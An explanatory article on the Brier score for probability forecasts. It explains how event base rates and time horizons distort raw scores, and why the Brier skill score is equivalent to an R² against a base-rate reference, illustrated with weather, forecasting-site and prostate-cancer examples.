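# Brier scores, base rates and skill: how an R² against a reference forecast corrects for event frequency, and where it falls short

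## What the Brier score measures and how the base rate enters it

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed it for grading forecasts of rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Meteorologists still use it, as do medical statisticians and some organisers of forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, a similar site, uses a logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

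A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, the best human forecasters stood at 0.086 in early 2026 and the best AI systems at 0.103. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds concede that few people could tell whether such numbers are impressive, which they attribute to the squared units. A more serious problem with raw scores is that their size depends on how often the forecast events happen. Someone who forecasts rare events can get a low score with almost no skill. The usual remedy is to divide by the score of a simple reference forecast, which gives a skill score, but this only partly solves the problem.

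### The ingredients, and five forecasts scored by hand

A binary event, such as rain tomorrow at a particular weather station, either happens or does not. A probability forecast assigns it a probability f between 0 and 1. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The time horizon is the time between the forecast and the date the outcome is settled, so a forecast on Monday about rain by Friday has a horizon of four days. The base rate, π, is the event's frequency in a given class of cases. If rain falls at the station on 110 days in a year, the base rate of a rainy day there is about 30%. The base rate depends on the class, so November days at the same station will have a different one.

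For N forecasts the Brier score is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here are five days of rain forecasts.

| Forecast | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | rain | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.0100 |
| 70% | dry | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.4900 |
| 50% | rain | (0.50 − 1)² = 0.2500 |
| 20% | dry | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.0400 |
| 5% | dry | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |

The errors add up to 0.7925, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.1585. More than half of the total comes from the second day. Had it rained then, the error would have been 0.09 instead of 0.49, and the same forecasts would have scored 0.0785. Luck matters less as the number of forecasts grows, but its effect shrinks slowly. MacKay (2025) calculates in *Who has the best probabilities* that over 100 questions about events with a true probability of one half, a forecaster who is always off by ten percentage points still has a 16% chance of beating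 someone who knows the true probabilities.

### Two scales in circulation

Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, such as "snow" and "no snow", and runs from 0 to 2. The version above counts only the event and runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no event, the original score is double the newer one, because a forecast that is 0.25 too low for snow is also 0.25 too high for no snow. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives an example in which forecasts of 75% and 92% for two days when it snowed score 0.03445 on the newer scale and 0.0689 on the original.

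The 0-to-1 scale is now more common for binary events, but much of the best-known evidence on human forecasting uses Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. The US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, which the Good Judgment Project won, used the original. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that someone who gave 80% forecasts there and was right 80% of the time would have scored 0.32, which is 0.16 on the newer scale. Giving even odds on every question would have scored 0.53 rather than the 0.50 expected for binary questions, presumably because some questions had more than two possible answers.

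Experts mix the scales up too. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) includes an example in which a forecaster gives Bashar al-Assad a 40% chance of losing power and he does lose it. The two-outcome sum is written out in full and comes to 0.72, but the printed result is 0.36, the one-outcome figure. MacKay gives baseline scores for two climates, 0.5 for the wetter one on the older scale and 0.09 for the drier one on the newer scale. On the newer scale, the wetter climate's score would be 0.25. Anyone comparing published Brier scores should first check that they use the same scale, because the two scales differ by a factor of two.

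### What a constant forecast scores

The base rate's part in the score is easiest to see with a forecaster who makes no distinctions at all and gives the same probability q in every case. In a share π of the cases the event happens, and the squared error is (1 − q)². In the rest it does not, and the squared error is q². So the expected score is

π(1 − q)² + (1 − π)q² = π − 2πq + q² = π(1 − π) + (q − π)²

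where the last step adds and subtracts π². If π is the frequency actually observed in the set, this is the exact score and not just the expected one.

The forecaster cannot change π(1 − π). The other part, (q − π)², is zero when q equals π and positive otherwise, so the base rate is the best constant forecast. An example in Brier's paper agrees with this. It rained on three of the ten days, and Brier calculated that a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 and a constant 20% would have scored 0.44, or 0.21 and 0.22 on the newer scale. The formula also gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.21 + (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.22 for the 20% forecast. The forecasts made for those days scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the newer scale, which is less than half the score of the best constant forecast.

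For a single event, let π now stand for the probability that the forecaster privately believes. The same algebra shows that the expected score is lowest when the stated q equals π, and that any exaggeration or hedging makes it worse. Someone who believes 80% expects to score 0.16 by saying 80% and 0.20 by saying 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if honest reporting is at least as good as any alternative, and strictly proper if it is the only best choice. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. Brier had already written that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones.

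Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the forecaster who believes 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for forecasting 80% and only 0.20 for forecasting 100%. Forecasters would then have an incentive to round their forecasts to 0% or 100%.

A prize or index based on a proper score need not be proper itself. MacKay's example is a winner-takes-all prize, which tempts forecasters in second or third place to gamble on extreme probabilities near the end instead of giving their real ones. Another example is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues proposed as a friendlier scale. It is one minus the square root of the Brier score, and they described it as strictly proper because the square root leaves rankings unchanged. A reader objected that on a single question the square root of the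 Brier score is just the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had published the proposal, agreed that the description was wrong and issued an addendum.

### How much the base rate matters

An error in the forecast probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of the error, so small errors add very little. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, compares this increase with the effect of the event's own probability. If the true probability is 10% and the forecast is 20%, the expected score rises by 0.01. If the true probability rises from 10% to 20% and the forecast matches it exactly, the expected score rises by 0.07. A change in the event's probability can therefore easily affect the score more than a difference in forecast quality does.

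The table gives the score of the base-rate forecast, π(1 − π), at five base rates, next to two cruder constants.

| Base rate | Always the base rate | Always 0% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0500 | 0.2500 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.1000 | 0.2500 |
| 30% | 0.2100 | 0.3000 | 0.2500 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 |

The base-rate forecast scores 0.09 for an event that happens 90% of the time, the same as for one that happens 10% of the time. When an event is rare, different forecasts can get nearly the same score. If an event happens 1% of the time, always forecasting 0% scores 0.0100 and always forecasting 1% scores 0.0099, and both round to 0.010.

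The Brier score's dependence on the base rate is well known to people who work with the score. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a machine learning paper that uses the score to grade predictions of whether a language model will succeed at a task, notes it. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, says that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score "without having any real skill".

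Suppose it rains on 1% of days in a desert town. A forecaster there who scores 0.05 does much worse than a constant forecast of 1%, which scores 0.0099, even though 0.05 looks like a good score. Forecasting an absurd 21% chance of rain every day would also score 0.05. Now take a place where it rains on half of all days. The best constant forecast there scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores 0.20 must be telling wet days from dry ones to some extent. For example, they could forecast 72% on half the days and 28% on the other half, and be right at those rates. These forecasts are useful, but their score is four times as high as the desert forecaster's.

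According to Life Club's summary of *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, a Brier score of 0.2 on the older scale (0.1 on the newer) would be poor for weather forecasts in Phoenix, Arizona, where sunshine is reliable, but world-class in Springfield, Missouri. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, and that otherwise one has to separate how predictable the events were from how well somebody predicted them.

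### Two common misreadings

A low Brier score does not prove good calibration, although many users assume it does. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% forecast happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast value. The desert forecaster who says 21% every day is badly miscalibrated but still scores 0.05.

Hoessly shows the same thing with simulated patients. He fitted models of osteoporosis and smoking to US health-survey data, treated the fitted risks as the truth, and drew outcomes from them. About 7% of the people in the data had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Predictions that overstated everyone's osteoporosis risk by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064, while predictions that matched the true smoking risks exactly had a median of 0.168. The exact predictions scored more than twice as badly because smoking is more common and harder to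 predict. A correct model can score worse than a flawed one even when the base rates match. In two further simulations, the event happened half the time on average. Correct probabilities that clustered towards the middle scored 0.200, while noisy versions of more spread-out probabilities scored 0.179.

The score also doesn't distinguish a consistent bias from scattered errors of the same size. Hoessly added ten points to every forecast in one simulation and randomly added or subtracted ten points in another, and the median score was 0.176 in both. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a low score. A forecaster who says 50% every day in a place where it rains half the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. Judging calibration requires a separate measure, such as the calibration term in Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the score.

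The other misreading is to treat 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast for any event. In an analysis of its own record on AI questions, Metaculus describes a forecaster who always says 50% as "completely ignorant" and uses that forecaster's score of 0.25 as the baseline to beat. The research group Epoch AI, explaining the Brier Index, calls its midpoint "an uninformed guess"; that midpoint corresponds to a Brier score of 0.25. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes the midpoint more carefully, as equivalent to always guessing coin-flip odds.

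Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25 on any set of events. This is the best an uninformed forecaster can do only if the base rate is 50% or the forecaster has no idea what it is. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, π, can forecast π every time and score π(1 − π), which is 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. By that standard, a score of 0.20 on such events is terrible, even though it is well below 0.25.

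Metaculus's community forecast scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, and its staff correctly argued that this is well below 0.25. Whether it also beats a forecast of the base rate depends on how many of the questions resolved yes. If about 29% did, a forecaster who knew that share in advance and answered "29%" to every question would have scored about the same.

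## Why raw Brier scores mislead across time horizons

A forecaster who knows only the base rate π scores π(1 − π), so the score to beat depends on the base rate. Base rates often change with the time horizon, because an event is more likely to happen by a later date and because people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future. Either effect can make long-range forecasts look better or worse than short-range ones, even when the forecasters are equally skilled.

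### Events that accumulate

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date: a war, a resignation, a product launch. The simplest model for such events is a constant hazard, which means that the event is equally likely to strike at any moment as long as it hasn't happened yet. With a hazard of h per year, the probability that it happens within t years is

π(t) = 1 − e^(−ht)

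The table uses a hazard of 0.1 a year.

| Time horizon | Base rate | Score of the base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | 0.086 |
| 5 years | 39.3% | 0.239 |
| 7 years | 50.3% | 0.250 |
| 20 years | 86.5% | 0.117 |

The score nearly triples between one year and five, peaks just before seven years, and falls to less than half its peak by year twenty. The forecaster knows the same thing, the hazard, at every horizon, but someone judging by raw scores would conclude that the forecaster is good at one-year forecasts, very bad at seven-year forecasts and fairly good again at twenty.

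Raw scores can also rank two sets of forecasts in the wrong order. Suppose someone scores 0.12 on one-year questions about these events and 0.18 on five-year questions. The one-year forecasts have the better raw score but do worse than always forecasting 9.5%, while the five-year forecasts comfortably beat always forecasting 39.3%.

The base-rate score peaks when the base rate reaches 50%, after about 0.69/h years. That is 1.4 years for a hazard of 0.5 a year and 69 years for a hazard of 0.01. Over the first few years, the score therefore rises with the time horizon for rare events but may already be falling for common ones. Forecasts that something will survive until a given date behave the same way, because swapping π for 1 − π leaves the score unchanged. For questions about a single moment, such as whether it will rain on 12 November, the base rate is the same whether the forecast is made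 a day or a month ahead.

### Different questions at long range

Long-range questions differ from short-range ones in more than their dates. In a 2021 study of long-range forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon considered the betting site PredictIt as a possible source of data. Most of its questions lasting over a year asked whether a named person would run for president, and many of those had low probabilities. A forecaster who always gave a low probability would get an excellent Brier score on such questions.

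The same forecaster can score differently on different subjects. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested language models on resolved questions from Polymarket, another betting site. On questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, four versions of Claude had overall Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. One of them, Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sports. If a platform's long-range questions included more weather and fewer sports, the model's score would improve at longer horizons because of that mix alone.

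On Metaculus, long-lived questions resolve yes less often. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reports a correlation of −0.129 between a question's lifespan and its base rate. Even a correlation this small matters because differences between Brier scores are also small. The average outcome in the paper's data was 0.365. If the correlation applies to yes-or-no questions (the outcome measure also covers rescaled numeric ones), a lifespan one standard deviation longer goes with a base rate about six percentage points lower. The base-rate forecast would then score 0.211 instead of 0.232, a difference about as large as the horizon effects discussed below.

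How researchers measure the horizon can change the base rate. Dillon measured it from the forecast to the actual resolution, not to the deadline in the question. A question about whether something will happen within five years can resolve yes at any time, but it can normally resolve no only at the end. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, 39.3% of such questions resolve yes early and the other 60.7% resolve no after five years. A forecaster who correctly gave every question a 39.3% chance would look far too pessimistic on those that ended early, which all resolved yes, and far too optimistic on those that ran the full five years, which all resolved no.

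Sorting by deadline avoids this problem but creates the opposite one in a young data set. A question with a 2040 deadline can have resolved by now only if it resolved early, usually as yes. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports that most long-term Metaculus forecasts were missing from its sample because the events had not yet been verified.

### Scores that improved with distance

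Dillon's main source was PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record and score forecasts. He collected 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 people on 14,033 questions. Scores improved as the horizon lengthened, which Dillon called surprising.

| Time horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
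| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column gives the expected score, which is what the same forecasts would get on average if they were perfectly calibrated. A calibrated forecast of f has an expected squared error of f(1 − f), so forecasts closer to 0% or 100% have a lower expected score. From the shortest horizon to the longest, the actual score improved by 0.022 and the expected score by 0.020. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore associated with more extreme forecasts.

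The gap between the two columns stayed between 0.022 and 0.024, but calibration could still have varied across horizons. The gap is the average of (o − f)(1 − 2f), which can be positive or negative. If events happen less often than forecast, forecasts above 50% add to the gap and forecasts below 50% subtract from it, so a growing bias in one direction can leave the gap almost unchanged.

Dillon's calibration charts show such a bias. On PredictionBook, events happened less often than people forecast, and the shortfall was larger at long horizons. It affected low forecasts as well as high ones, so a forecaster who said 30% was too high and, by the usual definition, underconfident. Dillon's overall measure of overconfidence fell from 10.4% at under a year to 8.2% at over five years, even though the bias towards "yes" grew. (The percentage is how far one would have to move every forecast towards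 50% to get the best Brier score.)

Dillon suggested that forecasters neglected base rates. Most questions asked whether a particular event would happen, and people may be reluctant to give a plausible-sounding event a very low probability when it has years to happen. Some questions split a topic into a full set of alternatives, such as ranges for the oil price, and in the sets he checked, the probabilities added up to roughly 100%. But the early resolution of "yes" questions could produce the same pattern even if forecasters were unbiased, and his charts cannot show how much of it comes from that.

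A change in who was forecasting probably doesn't explain the improvement. People who made only one forecast averaged a Brier score of 0.245, while people with over 100 averaged 0.153, so a different mix of forecasters could have changed the average. But Dillon compared the mix of novices and regulars at each horizon and found no difference large enough to matter.

On Metaculus, by contrast, scores got worse at longer horizons. Dillon scored the community forecast, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, on 798 resolved questions. The Brier score was 0.151 for horizons under a year, then 0.167 and 0.169 for the two longer groups. The published table labels those groups "2-4" and "5-10", which is almost certainly a mistake. An earlier table uses the same labels for the number of forecasts a person had made, and Metaculus had existed for only about six years. Dillon's discussion of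 the calibration charts mentions horizons of one to two years and over two years, so the two scores probably belong to those.

The expected scores under perfect calibration were 0.172, 0.193 and 0.192, all worse than the actual scores, so the community forecast was underconfident overall. It was very well calibrated at horizons under a year, but at longer horizons events again happened less often than forecast. Many questions also appear in more than one group, because Dillon counted each question in every group it passed through before resolving.

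### Simpson's paradox

Pooled Brier scores can improve at longer horizons even if every question is harder to forecast further ahead. Suppose scores worsen from 0.20 a month ahead to 0.23 a year ahead on hard questions, and from 0.08 to 0.11 on easy ones. If 80% of the one-month forecasts but only 20% of the one-year forecasts are on hard questions, the pooled score improves from 0.176 at one month to 0.134 at one year.

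This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a trend found within every group. It often appears when some groups have no data at later points on the axis. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) describes a case from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users write several answers in one session. Answers from longer sessions were more likely to be accepted. Only sessions with at least five answers have a fifth, so each later position in a session excludes more of the short sessions, which pushes the pooled acceptance rate up. Forecasting data have the same structure, because a question that lasted three months has no forecasts from a year ahead.

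In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher niplav looked for the paradox in data from the same two sites. niplav measured the relation between horizon and Brier score in three ways: across all forecasts, across questions (using each question's lifespan and average score), and among the forecasts on each question. A positive number in the table means that accuracy got worse as the horizon lengthened.

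| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled, correlation | −0.020 | +0.022 |
| Between questions, correlation | −0.052 | −0.010 |
| Within questions, change in score per day | +0.0025 | +0.0030 |

On PredictionBook the sign does reverse. Longer-lived questions got better scores, but on any given question the earlier forecasts tended to be worse. On Metaculus the between-question correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.81). niplav later obtained the full Metaculus data, with 228,872 forecasts on 916 questions. The pooled correlation was +0.083, and the average correlation within questions was +0.186. The between-question correlation was +0.017, again indistinguishable from zero. Grilo also found no relation between a question's lifespan and its score on Metaculus (correlation 0.010).

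The within-question slopes are rough. They average straight lines fitted to separate questions, and extending them to about a year gives impossible Brier scores above 1. For PredictionBook, niplav had to leave out questions with fewer than ten forecasts because the average slope was otherwise absurd. But Nuño Sempere found an effect of the same sign with a simpler method, described in the comments on niplav's post. He subtracted each question's average Brier score from the score of every forecast on it, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. Forecasts made further from resolution then did very slightly worse on both sites.

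Sempere had also found a serious flaw in the first version of the study, which grouped forecasts by horizon and correlated the groups' average scores with horizon. This produced a negative correlation for Metaculus too. When Sempere used the individual forecasts instead, the Metaculus correlation became slightly positive, and niplav rewrote the analysis.

Comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question doesn't hold the base rate fixed. In the earlier example of five-year questions with a hazard of 0.1, only 9.5% of those still open after four years will resolve yes in the final year. On these questions, the original forecast of 39.3% scores 0.175, and an updated forecast of 9.5% scores 0.086. The forecaster can halve the score just by accounting for the time that has passed. This probably explains some of the improvement that niplav and Sempere found within questions.

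### Separating the explanations

A trend in raw Brier scores across time horizons can come from changing base rates, a different selection of questions, Simpson's paradox, or a real change in accuracy. These explanations overlap. A change in the selection of questions can reverse a trend through Simpson's paradox, and the selected questions can be easier because their base rate is lower. Long-range questions can also be easier at the same base rate, for example if they are about slow-moving things like population.

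A falling base rate could account for all of the improvement in PredictionBook's Brier scores at longer horizons. Dillon's appendix gives the number of forecasts in each of ten probability bands at each horizon. If every forecast is placed at the midpoint of its band, the average is about 41% at under a year, 37% at one to three years, 33% at three to five and 30% at over five. These counts cover only 27,980 of the 47,548 forecasts, but they reproduce his expected scores to within 0.004. If events had happened as often as forecast, a constant base-rate forecast would have scored 0.242 at under a year and 0.209 at over five years. The actual scores of 0.162 and 0.140 are both 67% of those figures, so they would show no improvement relative to the base-rate forecast. Events actually happened less often than forecast, especially at long range, which makes the long-range scores look worse relative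 to a base-rate forecast.

Metaculus provides better evidence of a real loss of accuracy. In reply to a comment, Grilo reported that the community forecast's average score was 0.112 a month before resolution, 0.127 at six months and 0.145 at a year. Long-lived questions on Metaculus had lower base rates, which should have improved the scores at longer horizons, but the scores got worse. The sample shrinks from 1,463 questions at one month to 334 at a year, 57 at three years and 8 at five years. The three-year score of 0.133 was better than the one-year score, but that may just reflect which questions had run that long. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found no clear effect of horizon in its own forecasts.

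Betting market prices add a complication because they are not pure forecasts. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket contract that paid a dollar if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 and traded at around 96 cents for months. Buyers had to lock up their money until the contract paid out, so a price of 96 cents was compatible with near-certainty. Adjusting for this delay removed between 48% and 88% of the relation between horizon and price among near-certain contracts. Page and Clemen (2013) found, in 1,787 markets, that prices far from the closing date lean towards 50%. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), this lean was much stronger for sports markets more than a month from resolution than for markets in general, so a change in the mix of subjects would also change the apparent effect of the horizon.

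An experiment with known true probabilities can avoid most of these problems. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports one that varied the horizon and whether traders earned interest on their positions. Without interest, moving the horizon from four days to two years increased the average error of the final price by 0.72 percentage points, about a tenth of what theory predicted. The base rate couldn't interfere, because error was measured against the true probability rather than the outcome. But the experiment measured the effect of waiting for one's money, whereas long-range forecasts are usually expected to be worse because less information is available. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that both market prices and language models generally became more accurate as resolution approached, and attributed this to new information.

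For real forecasts, the most useful data would come from asking the same questions at several fixed horizons, with the target dates set in advance. The selection of questions then cannot change with the horizon, and early resolution cannot move a question from one horizon to another. ForecastBench does this for some of its questions. The sample in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has 200 of them, with horizons of 7, 30 and 90 days, 591 resolved outcomes in all and a base rate of 35%. Researchers would still need the base rate at each horizon, since an event can be more or less likely over 90 days than over 7, even when the question is worded the same way. They could then measure how far the forecasts beat a constant forecast at each horizon, and whether that margin shrinks as the horizon lengthens.

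### Can the base rates be recovered?

Neither Dillon nor niplav published base rates by horizon, and Dillon's tables are not enough to work them out. The Brier score can be written as

BS = mean(f²) − 2 × mean(f × o) + π

The counts in the appendix give a good estimate of mean(f²), but this leaves one equation with two unknowns. The average of f × o is missing, and it depends on how high the forecasts were for the events that happened.

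Dillon published a straight-line correction for each horizon, but these corrections don't give reliable base rates. For horizons of over five years, the corrected forecast is 0.859f − 0.109, where f is the original forecast. For the average forecast of 30%, this implies a base rate of about 15%. If the line described how often the events happened, the forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.08, but their score was 0.140. Dillon fitted the lines to half of the data, using only people with at least 25 forecasts, and the line for over five years gives negative probabilities for forecasts below about 13%. He advised treating the lines with caution.

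Sempere calculated overall base rates of 0.377 for PredictionBook and 0.316 for Metaculus. He presented them as the chance that a question resolves yes, but the code he posted averages over forecasts, so questions with many forecasts count for more. That is the right weighting for comparison with a pooled Brier score. But there is only one figure per site, so we can't tell from them whether base rates differ by time horizon.

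A reader could estimate the base rates by taking the event frequencies from Dillon's calibration charts and weighting them by the counts in the appendix. The data files that niplav posted would give exact base rates. Each row includes the outcome and the time from forecast to resolution, so anyone can group the rows by horizon and average the outcomes. Questions that resolved early would still distort these base rates. PredictionBook records both the date people expected to know the answer and the date someone judged the question, but niplav's file uses only the second.

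## The skill score as an R² against a reference forecast

Anyone who has the base rate for a set of questions can work out how far a forecaster improved on it. The usual method is to divide the forecaster's Brier score by the score of a reference forecast on the same questions, and to subtract the result from 1:

R² = 1 − BS/BS_ref

The skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the reference forecast's Brier score. The reference forecast usually gives the base rate for every question. In a town where it rains on half of all days, always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores 0.20 has a skill score of 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, a forecaster who scores 0.05 has a better raw score, but always forecasting 1% would score 0.0099, so the skill score is 1 − 0.05/0.0099 = −4.05.

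The formula is a special case of a general one that works for any measure of accuracy A:

skill = (A − A_ref)/(A_perfect − A_ref)

The skill score gives the improvement on the reference forecast as a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would bring. A perfect Brier score is 0, so the general formula reduces to 1 − (forecaster's score / reference's score), as the American Meteorological Society explains in its glossary. Because the skill score depends on a ratio, it is the same on both Brier scales, provided both scores use the same one. For Brier's ten days of rain forecasts, 1 − 0.19/0.42 and 1 − 0.095/0.21 both come to 0.55.

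### One quantity with several names

In regression, R² is the share of the variance in an outcome that the predictions account for. Textbooks write y for the outcomes, ȳ for their mean and p for the predictions:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − p)²/Σ(y − ȳ)²

For yes-or-no events, this R² equals the skill score against the base rate. The top sum adds up the squared errors of the forecasts, so it equals N × BS. The mean of a list of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so ȳ is the base rate π of the set. The bottom sum is therefore the total squared error of forecasting π every time, which is N × BS_ref, or Nπ(1 − π). The N cancels and leaves 1 − BS/BS_ref. In Brier's example the two sums are 0.95 and 2.1, which again gives 0.55.

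The proof requires the reference forecast to be the base rate of the same set of questions. We could still compute a skill score against last year's rain frequency, but it would generally differ from the regression R².

Weather forecasters call this quantity the Brier skill score. Medical statisticians call it the scaled Brier score or the index of prediction accuracy, a name Kattan and Gerds (2018) set out to popularise in *The index of prediction accuracy*. Gneiting and Resin (2022) point out in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* that hydrologists apply the same formula to quantities such as river flow and call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Gneiting and Resin also extend it to other kinds of error, under the name R*. The Brier skill scores in *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, and in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical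 Context* (2025) are also R² values, because both papers use the base rate of the evaluation data as the reference.

Switching from the Brier skill score to R² therefore changes only the name. If the skill score still depends on the base rate, reporting R² instead does not remove that dependence.

In least-squares regression with an intercept, R² lies between 0 and 1 on the data used for the fit, because the constant prediction ȳ is among the candidates and the method picks the one with the smallest squared error. Forecasts of the future are out of sample, where, as Gneiting and Resin note, the same formula can give negative values. A negative value means that the simple reference would have been the better forecast.

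### What 1, 0, negative values and 0.10 mean

To get a skill score of 1, a forecaster must give 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that doesn't. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020) notes that only deterministic forecasts can do this, however well calibrated the probabilistic ones are. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who knew them all exactly would typically have had a Brier score of 0.167 against a base-rate score of 0.25, for a skill score of 0.33. For smoking, which had a base rate of 26%, the exact risks earned a skill score of only about 0.13. Hoessly adds that a Brier score of 0 on clinical data, which would mean a skill score of 1, may well point to an error in the analysis.

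Wheatcroft (2019) raises this objection, among others, to skill scores in general in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*. A skill score of 0.33 suggests that two thirds of the possible improvement remains, when there may be none left. Dividing by the gap between the reference and the best achievable probability forecast would be more informative, but Wheatcroft concedes that nobody knows the best achievable score in practice.

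A skill score of 0 means the forecaster did exactly as well as the reference. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, treats zero as the limit of predictability. The raw weather model had little skill beyond 12 hours, while the study's method still had skill at 21 hours, the longest horizon it covered.

The skill score has a lower limit at any given base rate π, but no single limit holds for all base rates. A forecaster who is certain and wrong every time has a Brier score of 1 and so a skill score of 1 − 1/(π(1 − π)), which is −3 at a base rate of 50% and about −100 at a base rate of 1%.

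Kattan and Gerds consider it an advantage that the score can go below zero. They compare three models that use no information about individual patients. The first gives everybody the overall risk, the second gives each patient a random number between 0 and 1, and the third gives each patient 0 or 1 at random. The concordance statistic, a popular measure in medicine, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who doesn't. It is 0.5 for all three models, but at a base rate of 50% their skill scores would be 0, −0.33 and −1 (if the third model gives 0 and 1 with equal probability). Kattan and Gerds call the first model useless and the other two harmful, because a doctor might act on a confident but random prediction.

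A skill score of 0.10 means that the forecaster's squared error was a tenth lower than the reference's, not that they foresaw a tenth of the events. For example, if the base rate is 10%, a forecaster might say 19.5% for half of the cases and 0.5% for the rest, with events occurring at those rates. Their Brier score is 0.081, compared with 0.090 for always forecasting the base rate, so their skill score is 0.10, even though they never gave an event a probability above 50%. At a base rate of 50%, calibrated forecasts of 66% for half of the cases and 34% for the rest also have a skill score of 0.10, but about two thirds of the events follow a forecast above 50%.

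Wheatcroft doubts that percentages of squared error mean much to anyone. Most people understand a 25% reduction in the average miss, such as from 4 to 3, but a 25% reduction in squared error has no everyday meaning. Taking the square root helps somewhat. For example, a skill score of 0.10 corresponds to a root-mean-square error about 5% below the reference's.

### An example from prostate cancer

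Kattan and Gerds illustrate the measure with 217 men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer rather than treating it immediately. They fitted a model with seven variables to 137 of the men and tested it on the other 80. The model had a Brier score of 16.2% for predicting whether the cancer would progress within a year, and the base-rate forecast had a score of 17.4%. Medical papers often write Brier scores as percentages, so these are 0.162 and 0.174. The reported skill score is 7.28%.

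Dividing the printed figures gives 1 − 16.2/17.4 = 6.9% instead. The difference is due to rounding. The two Brier scores are only 1.2 points apart, so with a rounding error of up to 0.05 points in each, the skill score could be anywhere from about 6.3% to 7.4%. If 18 of the 80 men progressed, the base-rate forecast scored 17.44%, and a skill score of 7.28% puts the model at 16.17%. Both round to the printed figures.

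The model thus removed about a fourteenth of the squared error. Nearly all of that reduction came from one variable, a protein marker called ERG. Without it, the skill score fell by 6.3 percentage points, to about 1%.

Kattan and Gerds also made predictions at longer horizons.

| Time horizon | Outcome | Model | Base rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Progression | 16.2% | 17.4% | 7.3% |
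| 3 years | Progression or death | 21.4% | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| 4 years | Progression, allowing for deaths from other causes | 20.4% | 25.0% | 18.3% |

The one-year predictions had the best raw Brier score but the worst skill score. Reversals like this lead people to adopt skill scores, but here the outcome changes along with the horizon, and Kattan and Gerds warn against comparing skill scores across different outcomes. They also say that the measure depends on how common the outcome is, so it doesn't transfer easily from one population to another.

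With 80 patients, the skill score is also very uncertain. Kattan and Gerds found that their results depended considerably on the random split. In *Index of Prediction Accuracy (IPA)*, a guide to his software, Gerds repeats the one-year analysis on simulated patients and, by coincidence, gets 7.3% again. Even with 208 patients in the test set, the interval runs from 0.4% to 14.2%. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino conclude in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* that, for infrequent events, establishing that a forecaster has any skill takes a few hundred forecasts.

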